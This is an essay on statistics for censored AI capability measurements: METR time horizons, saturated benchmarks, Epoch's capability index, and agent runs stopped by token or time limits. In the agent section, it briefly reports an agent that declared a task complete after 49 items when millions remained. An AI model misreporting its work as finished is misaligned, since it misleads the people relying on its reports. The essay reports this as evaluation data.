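# Censored measurements of AI capability: benchmark ceilings, runs cut off by limits, and the bias from filling in conditional means

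## Where bounds replace measurements in a capability trend

Researchers track AI progress by testing models as companies release them, reducing each model's results to a single number, and fitting a line to those numbers against the release dates. Forecasts and policy arguments about how fast AI is improving draw on the slope of this line, the capability trend. Fitting the line is routine when every model has a measured value, but some models have only a lower bound, because the test cannot measure how far their ability exceeds it.

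The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit that rates software tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's time horizon is the human task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its horizon was "at least 16 hours", according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Since May, METR's public chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes such capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

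One could plot Mythos at its lower bound of 16 hours as if that were a measurement, or leave it out of the trend. A more sophisticated option is conditional-mean imputation, which replaces the bound with the average value expected given that the true value is higher. Whether imputation distorts the trend depends heavily on the bounded quantity's role in the regression.

### Censored, truncated and missing values

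Suppose ten programmers attempt the same task in an office that closes after eight hours. Seven finish. The other three are still working at closing time, so the organiser records their times as "more than 8 hours". Those three times are censored observations, meaning measurements known only to lie beyond some bound. They are right-censored because the true times are above the bound.

Now suppose the organiser records only the finishers. This is truncation, where cases are left out of the data entirely because their values lie beyond a bound. An analyst cannot tell from the file how many people are missing.

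Ordinary missing data are different again. If the stopwatch broke during one programmer's attempt, the file still has her row and her years of experience, but we can't tell from the empty cell whether she took twenty minutes or seven hours.

Statisticians write censored data with two columns. Betensky (2016), in *Statistical Methods for Alzheimer’s Disease Studies*, uses X for the true value and C for the bound, and records

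U = min(X, C), together with a flag δ that equals 1 if X < C and 0 otherwise.

A programmer who finished in five hours has U = 5 and δ = 1, while one still working at closing time, after eight hours, has U = 8 and δ = 0. The flag δ distinguishes "took eight hours" from "took more than eight hours", so an analyst who discards it treats a lower bound as a measurement.

### From task results to a doubling time

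*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, using 170 tasks and 13 models released from 2019 to 2025. The method consists of two regressions run in sequence.

The first concerns a single model. Every task has a length t, the time it takes a skilled person. The model attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study), and METR converts each result to a success or a failure. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve for the probability p that the model succeeds:

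p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, which, with natural logarithms, simplifies the formula to p = h / (h + t). Under this formula, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, about 20% for a four-hour task and 11% for an eight-hour one.

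To choose h and β, METR looks for the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as a sum over tasks of

w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)),

where S is the share of the model's runs on a task that succeeded. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, which keeps twenty variants of one puzzle from swamping the rest. Each model gets its own fit, so adding a new model leaves the old horizons alone.

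A horizon always refers to some collection of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define a success curve as the average chance of success over tasks of length t drawn from a given distribution, and the horizon as the length at which that curve crosses 50%. The average can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

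The second regression has one data point per model. METR fits a straight line by ordinary least squares:

log h = a + b × (release date).

If b is the slope of the natural logarithm of the horizon h, with dates measured in years, then h doubles every ln 2 / b years. With b = 1.19, the horizon grows by a factor of e^1.19, or about 3.3, each year and doubles every 0.693 / 1.19 = 0.58 years, or 212 days. Kwa and colleagues reported this doubling time with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days, which corresponds to between 2.8-fold and 4.4-fold growth per year.

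Small differences in doubling time can mean large differences in growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026. Those figures correspond to roughly tenfold and seventeenfold growth a year. When a model's time horizon is known only as a bound, entering it at 32 hours instead of 16 adds one doubling, or about seven months of progress on the original 212-day trend.

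The first regression does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian stress this because it means that the exponential growth is not built into the horizons but appears when one plots them. It also means that the two regressions have different outcomes and explanatory variables, which matters once some of the numbers are bounds.

### Four places where a bound can enter

The most familiar bound is a benchmark score at its ceiling, the highest value the test can register. A perfect score puts only a lower limit on a model's latent capability, the unobserved quantity that the score is taken to reflect. The test records each right answer exactly, so the total is a bound only when someone reads it as an amount of capability. Faulty questions can push the ceiling below 100%. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a September 2026 study of how well an OpenAI model performs without writing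 out its reasoning first, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% or better on 10 of 37 benchmarks. The earlier GPT-5.5 had saturated four. According to the study, an S-shaped fit becomes less appropriate when so many scores are near the top.

Agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps with software tools, raise a different problem because somebody has to decide when to stop them. METR gives each run a budget of time and tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes), and afterwards checks whether the token budget was sufficient. A run that exhausts its budget has not succeeded yet. If the evaluator marks it as a failure, it counts the same as a run in which the agent confidently submitted a wrong answer. That is correct if the question is whether the agent can do the task within the budget. But the run doesn't show whether the agent could do the task at all, and the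 token budget is only a lower bound on the number of tokens it would need.

Task lengths are based on how long people take, and people run out of time as well. METR times professionals on its tasks, calling these runs human baselines, and takes the geometric mean (an average on the logarithmic scale) of the successful times. For HCAST, the suite that supplied 97 of the original tasks, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, dropping failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. They had to rely on researchers' estimates for 21 of the 97 tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite have lengths based on a value from an expert.

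*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's averages ignore failed attempts. In March 2026, METR listed accounting for these attempts among the reasonable changes it had not been able to make for its study of modelling assumptions. How much we can learn from a failed attempt depends on how it failed. Someone who was still working when time ran out would have needed longer than the time limit. If someone instead submitted a wrong answer after two hours, their time gives a bound only if we assume that they would have found the right answer with more time, which seems generous for some people on some tasks.

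The Mythos case concerns the longest tasks in METR's suite, none of which is longer than 30 hours and few of which come close. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra had joined METR, counts 19 tasks with an estimated length above eight hours, of which Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 at least some of the time. For a model like that, success drops below half near or past the longest tasks, where few data constrain the curve. If a model passed every run on every task, no value of the horizon h would maximise the likelihood, because a longer one would always fit better. The data would then supply only a lower bound.

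### Outcomes and explanatory variables

A regression predicts an outcome from one or more explanatory variables, also called covariates. The bounds are split unevenly between outcomes and covariates.

| Bounded quantity | Regression that uses it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Capability behind a benchmark score at its ceiling | Capability on release date | Outcome |
| Eventual success, or tokens needed, in a cut-off agent run | Agent performance on human task length | Outcome |
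| Human completion time after a failed or timed-out baseline | Agent success on human task length | Explanatory variable |
| Time horizon beyond the longest tasks | Log horizon on release date | Outcome |

Release date, the explanatory variable in the trend itself, is a matter of public record and never censored.

It matters whether the censored variable is the outcome or the explanatory variable, because a regression only describes how the outcome is distributed at each value of the explanatory variable. When the outcome is censored, that description is enough. The analyst can calculate the probability that a model's horizon exceeds 16 hours from the regression line, the scatter around it and the model's release date.

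When an explanatory variable is censored, the fitted model does not describe how its missing values are distributed. METR's curve gives the chance that an agent solves a task of a given length, but not how common tasks of each length are. An analyst who knows only that a task takes people more than four hours must therefore also make assumptions about the distribution of task lengths. The agents' results are further evidence about the task's length. If every agent fails the task, that raises the odds that it takes twenty hours rather than five, and a value filled in from the distribution of task lengths alone ignores this evidence.

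For these reasons a theorem about one case does not carry over to the other. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with patients still alive when a study ends, is mostly about censored outcomes. Work on censored explanatory variables is thinner, and most of it, Betensky observed in 2016, addressed limits of detection, where an instrument cannot register values beyond some threshold. Her own problem looks more like METR's human baselines. She wanted to know whether the age at which a mother developed dementia predicts the build-up of beta-amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, in her grown-up child. Her regression was

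Y = α₀ + α₁X + α₂Z + ε,

with amyloid as Y, the mother's age at onset as X, and the child's own age, education and gender as Z. Among 147 participants, 70% had a censored X, and the bound could differ from one family to the next.

The same measurement can also change roles partway through an analysis. When METR estimates a task's length from several timed attempts, human time is the outcome, and standard survival analysis suits it. METR then uses the estimated length as t in the logistic curve, where any uncertainty about it becomes uncertainty about an explanatory variable.

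### Noninformative censoring and complete cases

The reason an observation stopped also matters. Censoring is noninformative if, once we know the other variables, we learn from the bound only that the true value lies beyond it. This holds if every programmer has to stop after eight hours because the office closes, but not if one leaves after two hours because she is stuck. She would probably have needed longer than a colleague who had also worked for two hours but was making progress.

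Whether censoring is informative depends on which other variables the analysis includes. If an evaluator allows people eight hours on tasks that look short and thirty hours on tasks that look long, a high limit suggests that the task really is long. Among tasks that looked equally long, the limit adds no information about length, so the censoring is informative only for an analyst who doesn't have the evaluator's first guesses. Similarly, only the newest models exceed the range of METR's task list, but this doesn't make the censoring informative, because the regression already includes the release date.

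Betensky assumes that the censoring mechanism is independent of X. This is plausible for a fixed closing time, but much less plausible for professionals who can see that a task is going badly and who, as Kwa and colleagues describe, earn bonuses for finishing successfully and for beating other people's times.

The simplest response to censored data is complete-case analysis, which fits only the uncensored observations. Betensky also calls it the most common approach, though in her study it discarded seven participants in ten. In a capability trend, it would exclude Mythos. METR applies the same idea to individual attempts when it sets task lengths. Within each task, it averages the successes and drops the failures, and it uses an expert's judgement only when it lacks usable successes.

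Dropping censored cases always loses information, because even a bound such as "more than eight hours" is informative. Whether it also shifts the fitted line depends on further assumptions, which are hard to look up for explanatory variables. Ashner (2023), in *Exploring the validity of the complete case analysis for regression models*, treats a randomly right-censored covariate as a special kind of missing covariate and finds that different authors justify complete-case analysis with different assumptions, which confuses people who have to use it. Ashner arranges these assumptions in a hierarchy and derives one sufficient condition to consider before dropping cases.

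## Benchmark scores at the ceiling

A model that answers 194 of 200 questions correctly has scored exactly 97%, but that score can be a lower bound on the model's latent capability. A model slightly too good for the questions and one far too good for them will both score close to 100%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, compare this to right censoring in survival analysis, because the true value is larger than the score recorded at the ceiling.

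A score of 97% may be a bound or an imprecise measurement, depending on the test. The simplest case is a hard ceiling, where the model has solved every item and its score can't rise even if the model improves.

A benchmark gradually gets worse at distinguishing models before any of them reaches a perfect score. Suppose 180 of the 200 questions are so easy that every recent model gets them right. A model that scores 95% has then solved ten of the remaining 20. Only those 20 questions can distinguish recent models, so the score still measures their ability, but only roughly.

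Faulty questions lower a benchmark's ceiling by an unknown amount. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 97%, and that score is a bound although it looks like a measurement. Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, as an example. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

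### What 200 questions can measure

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, makes the chance of a right answer depend on the gap between the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty d. In its simplest form,

p = σ(θ − d).

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits, with difficulty in place of the logarithm of task length. A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher, and about a 95% chance if it is three units higher.

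Suppose all 200 questions have a difficulty of zero and a model gets k of them right. The log-likelihood of an ability θ is

k log p + (200 − k) log(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to θ is k − 200p. The best estimate is where the slope is zero, which means p = k/200. How precise this estimate is depends on how sharply the log-likelihood bends there. The bend equals 200 × p(1 − p), a quantity statisticians call the Fisher information, and the standard error of θ is one divided by its square root.

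Each question therefore contributes p(1 − p) to the information, which is 0.25 for a model that gets 50% right, 0.0475 at 95%, and 0.0099 at 99%. To measure the ability of a 95% model as precisely as 200 questions measure that of a 50% model, an evaluator would need more than 1,000 questions of the same difficulty.

At a perfect score, the slope of the log-likelihood is 200(1 − p), which is positive for every finite θ, so the ability estimate is infinite, as a time horizon would be if a model passed every task. One can still calculate a lower limit, the ability at which a model has a 2.5% chance of a perfect score. Solving p^200 = 0.025 gives p = 0.982, or an ability of 3.98.

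The table gives 95% intervals for several scores, first with a correct answer key and then with four wrong answers in the key (2% of the test). It assumes that a right answer to one of those four questions always counts as wrong, and that the analyst in the last column knows about the errors.

| Questions marked correct | Ability, if the key is sound | Ability, if four answers in the key are wrong |
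|---|---|---|
| 100 (50%) | −0.28 to 0.28 | −0.24 to 0.32 |
| 190 (95%) | 2.31 to 3.58 | 2.64 to 4.27 |
| 196 (98%) | 2.90 to 4.88 | 3.96 or more |
| 200 (100%) | 3.98 or more | Requires four wrong answers that match the key |

Errors in the answer key hardly matter in the middle of the range, but at the top they can make a censored score look like an ordinary measurement. With four wrong answers in the key, a model that answers all 200 questions correctly scores 196, so that score gives only a lower limit on its ability. An analyst who trusts the key will instead report an ability of 3.89 with an upper limit of 4.88, and will report the same for every such model, however far its ability exceeds what the test can measure. The analyst has no reason to flag these values as censored. A score of 200 would suggest that the model saw the answer key in training, since it would have to reproduce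 all four mistakes.

### Steady growth that looks like a slowdown

Suppose capability grows by exactly one unit a year, and developers test a new model on these 200 questions every year. Without random noise, the scores would be as follows.

| Year | True capability | Score, sound key | Score, 2% of key wrong | Logit of the score in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | −0.04 |
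| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 71.6% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 86.3% | 1.84 |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 93.4% | 2.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 96.2% | 3.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 3.60 |

With a sound key, the score rises by 19 points a year over the first two years and by 5 points a year over the next two. Anyone looking only at the percentages would conclude that progress had slowed almost fourfold. A straight line through the scores from years 0 to 4 also gives a poor forecast, because it predicts 116% in year 5.

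The usual correction replaces each score p with its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the S-shaped curve. This recovers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the sound-key column, and the slowdown disappears.

But the logit of a perfect score is infinite, so the analyst has to enter another value. Entering 99.9% gives a logit of 6.9, and 99.99% gives 9.2. Deducting half a question from a perfect score on this test gives 6.0. The data give no reason to prefer any of these values. The choice usually affects the newest model, which is at the end of the line, where a single point has the most influence on the slope.

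The transformation also leaves the noise uneven. The standard error is 0.14 units in year 0 and 0.53 in year 4, yet an ordinary least-squares fit weights both years equally. The transformation cannot correct for an unknown ceiling either. In the last column of the table, the yearly gain shrinks from 0.97 to 0.36 units, although true capability grows by one unit every year.

Psychologists have the same problem when they test people repeatedly. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) cites a finding that at least a quarter of short word-list memory tasks have ceiling effects. To measure how such ceilings affect growth estimates, Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 200 people taking a test five times. On average, scores rose in a straight line, by 5.0 points in total. The researchers then replaced every score above a threshold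 with the threshold itself, and fitted a standard growth model that ignored this ceiling.

| People at the ceiling on the last occasion | Estimated improvement (true value 5.0) | Simulations in which a test correctly chose a straight line over a curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.01 | 95.4% |
| 18% | 4.75 | 34.2% |
| 29% | 4.52 | 2.2% |
| 43% | 4.16 | 0% |

The estimated total improvement was only 17% too low in the worst case, but the ceiling distorted the shape of the curve much more. With 43% of people at the ceiling, estimated growth fell from 1.2 points between the first two occasions to 0.75 between the last two, when true growth was 1.25 throughout. Even with 18% at the ceiling, the statistical test usually indicated a curve. People who started higher also appeared to improve less, with an estimated correlation of −0.60 between starting level and growth when the true correlation was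 zero.

Neither deleting everyone who had hit the ceiling nor treating the ceiling scores as missing removed the bias. A Tobit model, which uses those scores as lower bounds, performed very well, but the data were designed to satisfy its assumptions.

Ceilings may distort AI capability trends more than this simulation suggests. More than half of the simulated people were still below the ceiling on the last occasion, and their scores showed how fast the group was improving. On an old AI benchmark, every recent frontier model may be at the ceiling.

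### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text-based benchmarks and asked how well each one still separated the best models. Their saturation index compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and S = exp(−R²),

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the top five models are closer together than the noise, R is small and S is close to 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

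The figure of 29 depends a good deal on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so a 200-question test counts as if it had 14. A test of that size with scores around 95% then counts as highly saturated if the top five models are within about five percentage points of each other. With the full 200 questions in the formula, they would have to be within 1.3 points. The ranking of the benchmarks is more trustworthy than the headline share. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual test sizes, the order stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories.

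A high index doesn't prove censoring either. The formula uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models tied at 40% would also get a high index, though they may be equally capable and their scores are not lower bounds. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and reserve "saturation" for models that are also near the ceiling, but they concede that the two are often hard to tell apart.

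In a regression that included all the candidate predictors of saturation, a benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, though this difference was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller SE and therefore a lower index.

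Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with hidden test questions were about as saturated as public ones, but there were only four of them, so this is weak evidence. Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice, and generating questions from templates made no difference. Multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

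Most benchmarks keep the same questions while models improve, so as a benchmark ages, ceiling scores accumulate among the newest models. This is a problem for fitting a capability trend because these scores cluster at one end of the regression line.

### Joining benchmarks of different difficulty

One way past a ceiling is to bring in a harder test, but then someone has to put the two tests on the same scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The underlying model comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind:

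expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The formula treats a whole benchmark as one question with a fractional score. The fit estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, without using release dates.

Models that have taken more than one test join the benchmarks together. Suppose every slope is 1. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a medium one. Since the logit of 10% is −2.2, the medium benchmark must be 2.2 units harder. Model B scores 50% on the medium benchmark and 10% on a hard one, so the hard one is 2.2 units harder than the medium one. If Model C then scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it is 4.4 units more capable than Model A, even if the two have never taken the same test. Model C should score about 99%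 on the easy benchmark, but it would be hard to tell from that score alone how far ahead it was.

A saturated benchmark is still useful in this scheme because it separates the older models, which extends the trend further back. How soon a benchmark stops separating models depends on its slope as well as its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model must gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. The formula gives a model with an index of 165 an expected score of 98% on ARC-AGI but 83% on WeirdML.

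*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the same index, estimates the loss of precision. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, would place a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. Epoch AI estimates recent frontier progress at 14 points a year, so a 4-point error equals more than three months of progress. The post assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere, but acknowledges that this is a poor assumption near the ends of the range. If the noise shrinks near the ceiling, as it does in Epoch's current method, the 4-point margin falls below 2 points.

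In the original paper, Ho and colleagues used least squares. Epoch now fits a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability. The model treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 but not 0 or 1 themselves. Epoch therefore clips scores to between 0.001 and 0.999 before fitting.

A perfect score thus enters the index as a measurement of 99.9% rather than as a bound. Under a beta distribution, an extremely capable model should score even closer to 1 than 0.999, so a recorded 0.999 counts as evidence against such high capability. With ARC-AGI's slope, once a model is far above the benchmark's difficulty, each additional five index points cuts the likelihood of that score by about two thirds. If the fit treated the score as censored, the likelihood would level off instead. The ceiling score should lower a model's estimated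 capability only slightly if the model also has scores in the middle of the range. At a typical noise level (a standard deviation of 0.1 for scores near 50%), one mid-range score carries about six times as much information as one at the ceiling.

Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%, and then keeps all its other scores too. This rule keeps out models the index has little information about, but it could also exclude the very best ones. A model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would be left out, which would truncate the trend at the top. Only a steady supply of harder benchmarks prevents this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which looks for a speed-up in four metrics, describes the shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases as its limiting factor.

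Unknown ceilings are also a problem because the fitted curve always rises to 100%. Suppose a benchmark had ARC-AGI's slope and its errors capped scores at 93%. Those scores would place a model about 12 points above the benchmark's difficulty even if the model belonged 30 points above it. Results from harder benchmarks would raise the estimate, but the capped scores would still bias it downward unless someone corrected them first.

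Ceiling effects can still bias estimates from an item response model. *How Scoring Approaches Impact Estimates of Growth* (2024), a study of psychological surveys whose questions were too easy, found substantial bias in growth estimates from both simple totals and item response models that, like Epoch's, assume a single underlying trait. Epoch's main advantage over those surveys is its harder benchmarks.

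### Whether capability has a scale

A more basic objection to all of these calculations is that capability has no natural unit. Scores can put models in order, but the distances between them depend on the curve the analyst chooses. On the logit scale, the step from 98% to 99% is almost 18 times as large as the step from 50% to 51%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two steps are equal. It fitted their data about as well as the S-shaped curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4%. The two curves disagree most near the ceiling, so it is hard to tell from the data how large a step near the ceiling really is. Stretching the scale in the right places can also turn a straight trend into an accelerating one without changing the order of any two models.

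The objection applies especially to imputation, because averages depend on the scale. If a model's time horizon is equally likely to be 16 or 64 hours, the average is 40 hours, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 32 hours.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* answers that the index is linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that absolute values mean nothing, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. This does little to answer the objection to the choice of a logistic curve, because the two jumps are equal only if that curve is assumed.

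Using a quantity with its own unit, such as hours of human work, doesn't settle which scale is right for capability. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates track the logarithm of METR's time horizon closely, with an R² of 0.85. The two scales are therefore roughly linear transformations of each other over the range tested, but this doesn't establish that either is the right one. Plotting plain hours instead of their logarithm would still give a very different curve.

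Censoring is a problem even if capability has no true scale. A model that has solved every question is at least as capable as one that only just manages to, however the scale is stretched. Bias can be defined on whichever scale the analyst picks, as the difference between the fitted line and the line that would have been fitted if the test had included enough harder questions. This bias is defined for logits, Epoch's index and log hours, and may differ between them. The lack of a true scale does undermine any claim that AI progress itself has sped up or slowed down when the evidence is a bend in the line on only one of these scales.

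## Agent runs stopped by time, step or token limits

Harder tasks raise a benchmark's ceiling, but they also take agents longer, and every evaluator has to stop a run at some point. Let T be the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed at a task, and let c be the agent's token budget (steps or hours would also work). As with the timed programmers, the evaluator records min(T, c) and a flag, which is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if the run was still going at the limit.

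*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses this notation and sets T to infinity if the agent would never succeed. Survival analysis seldom needs this convention because every patient eventually dies, but agents often can't complete a task however long they run.

### Success within a budget and eventual success

An evaluator who counts cut-off runs as failures is estimating

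F(c) = P(T ≤ c),

the probability of success within the budget. There is nothing wrong with this quantity. A company deciding whether to spend 10 million tokens per task wants to know F(10 million), and if every run had that budget, the share of successes is an unbiased estimate of it. The same runs also give F for every smaller budget, because one can count the successes that came before any earlier point.

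The eventual success rate is the value that F approaches as the budget grows without limit. F(c) is a lower bound on it, and the difference can be anything from zero to the share of runs that the budget cut off.

If 30% of runs would never succeed, their T is infinite. The mean of T is then infinite too, both across all runs and among those that exceed the budget, so there is no finite number to impute. This problem doesn't arise when imputing the runtime of a program that is certain to finish. One could restrict the calculation to runs that would eventually succeed, but one can't tell from a cut-off run whether it is one of them.

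The median of T is still finite if more than half of all runs would succeed, and the restricted mean, the average of min(T, L) for some chosen limit L, always exists. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses a restricted mean for an experiment in which agents had to hold out for 20 steps without claiming a small reward early. Over four fifths never claimed it, so the data can't give an average time to claiming it, but they can give the average number of steps an agent held out, up to 20.

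### Wrong answers

A run can also end because the agent submits a wrong final answer. Statisticians call this a competing event because it prevents the event of interest from happening. It isn't censoring, since a larger budget would not have changed the result.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable programs, and limited each run to 5 million tokens. In 39 of the 60 runs, the agent ended the run by declaring the task complete. One agent did so with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. It had answered 49 items and thought there were no more, but the workload had millions. The researchers reran the runs that the budget had stopped, this time without the limit, and some of those agents improved substantially.

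The evaluator's rules determine whether an agent can try again after a wrong answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), let agents resubmit up to 999 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmission raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the agent learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. The researchers ended a run once an agent had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

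| Benchmark | Correct answer | Repeated answer | Budget exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

The budget stopped only about 1% of the unsuccessful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, but 39% on TerminalBench. Treating every unsuccessful run as censored would therefore be wrong for nearly all of those on SWE-Bench Pro. Runs stopped for repeated answers are harder to classify, because the agent might still have tried something new later. But the rule selects runs that look stuck, so treating them as censored would mean assuming that stuck runs have the same prospects as the others.

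### A Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

If all runs have the same budget, the analyst can estimate F by counting successes. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard tool for censored outcomes, becomes useful when budgets differ. Suppose an agent makes ten runs in several batches with different budgets. Four succeed, after 1, 3, 5 and 8 million tokens. The other six stop at 2, 4, 4, 6, 10 and 10 million, and the analyst assumes they all ran out of budget. The raw success rate of 40% mixes budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens and doesn't estimate F at any single budget.

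At each success, the estimator computes the share of runs still going that did not succeed at that point. Multiplying the shares for all successes up to t tokens gives the survival function S(t), the probability that a run needs more than t tokens.

| Million tokens | Runs still going | Share not succeeding here | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.63 |
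| 8 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.42 |

The estimated chance of success within 10 million tokens is therefore 58%. This assumes noninformative censoring, which would not hold if an operator had stopped runs that looked hopeless.

Now suppose the runs ending at 2 and 6 million tokens had submitted wrong answers. The calculation above gave these two runs the same chance of later success as the others, when they had none. The right calculation, called the Aalen–Johansen estimator, tracks the probability that a run is still going. Each success or wrong answer moves a share of that probability, one divided by the number of runs still going just before it, into the column for that outcome.

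| Million tokens | Event | Runs still going | Succeeded so far | Wrong so far | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Wrong answer | 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Success | 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 5 | Success | 5 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 6 | Wrong answer | 4 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 8 | Success | 3 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The chance of success within 10 million tokens falls from 58% to 48%. The chance of eventual success is between 48% and 76%, depending on how the 28% still running at that point would have ended, and nothing in the ten runs narrows that range.

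### The five-hour cap in Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) report how often runs reached the time limit in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark built from projects that professionals had already completed at work. The software stops any run that reaches five hours, and the usual scoring program marks whatever files the agent has produced, so a stopped run can still earn points. The 3.8% of runs that reached the limit had a mean score of 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the rest.

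| Difficulty tier | Mean score of runs that ended earlier | Mean score of runs at the cap | Share of runs reaching the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (easiest) | 48.6 | 39.2 | 3.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 25.9 | 17.7 | 3.2% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 7.0 | 1.3 | 6.4% |

The cap does not explain all of the 12.5-point gap. Runs in the hardest tier time out twice as often, and their scores are low anyway. When the tiers are weighted by their number of tasks, this difference in the mix of tiers accounts for about five of the 12.5 points.

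The gap that remains within each tier still comes from comparing different runs. A run may last five hours because the task is long, because the agent is stuck, or because the agent framework (the software around the model) is slow. With the OpenClaw framework, 5.7% of runs timed out, compared with only 0.3% with OpenHands. A stuck agent would probably have scored badly after ten hours too. Measuring the effect of more time requires comparing the same runs at five hours and at ten, but Sun and colleagues stopped every run at five.

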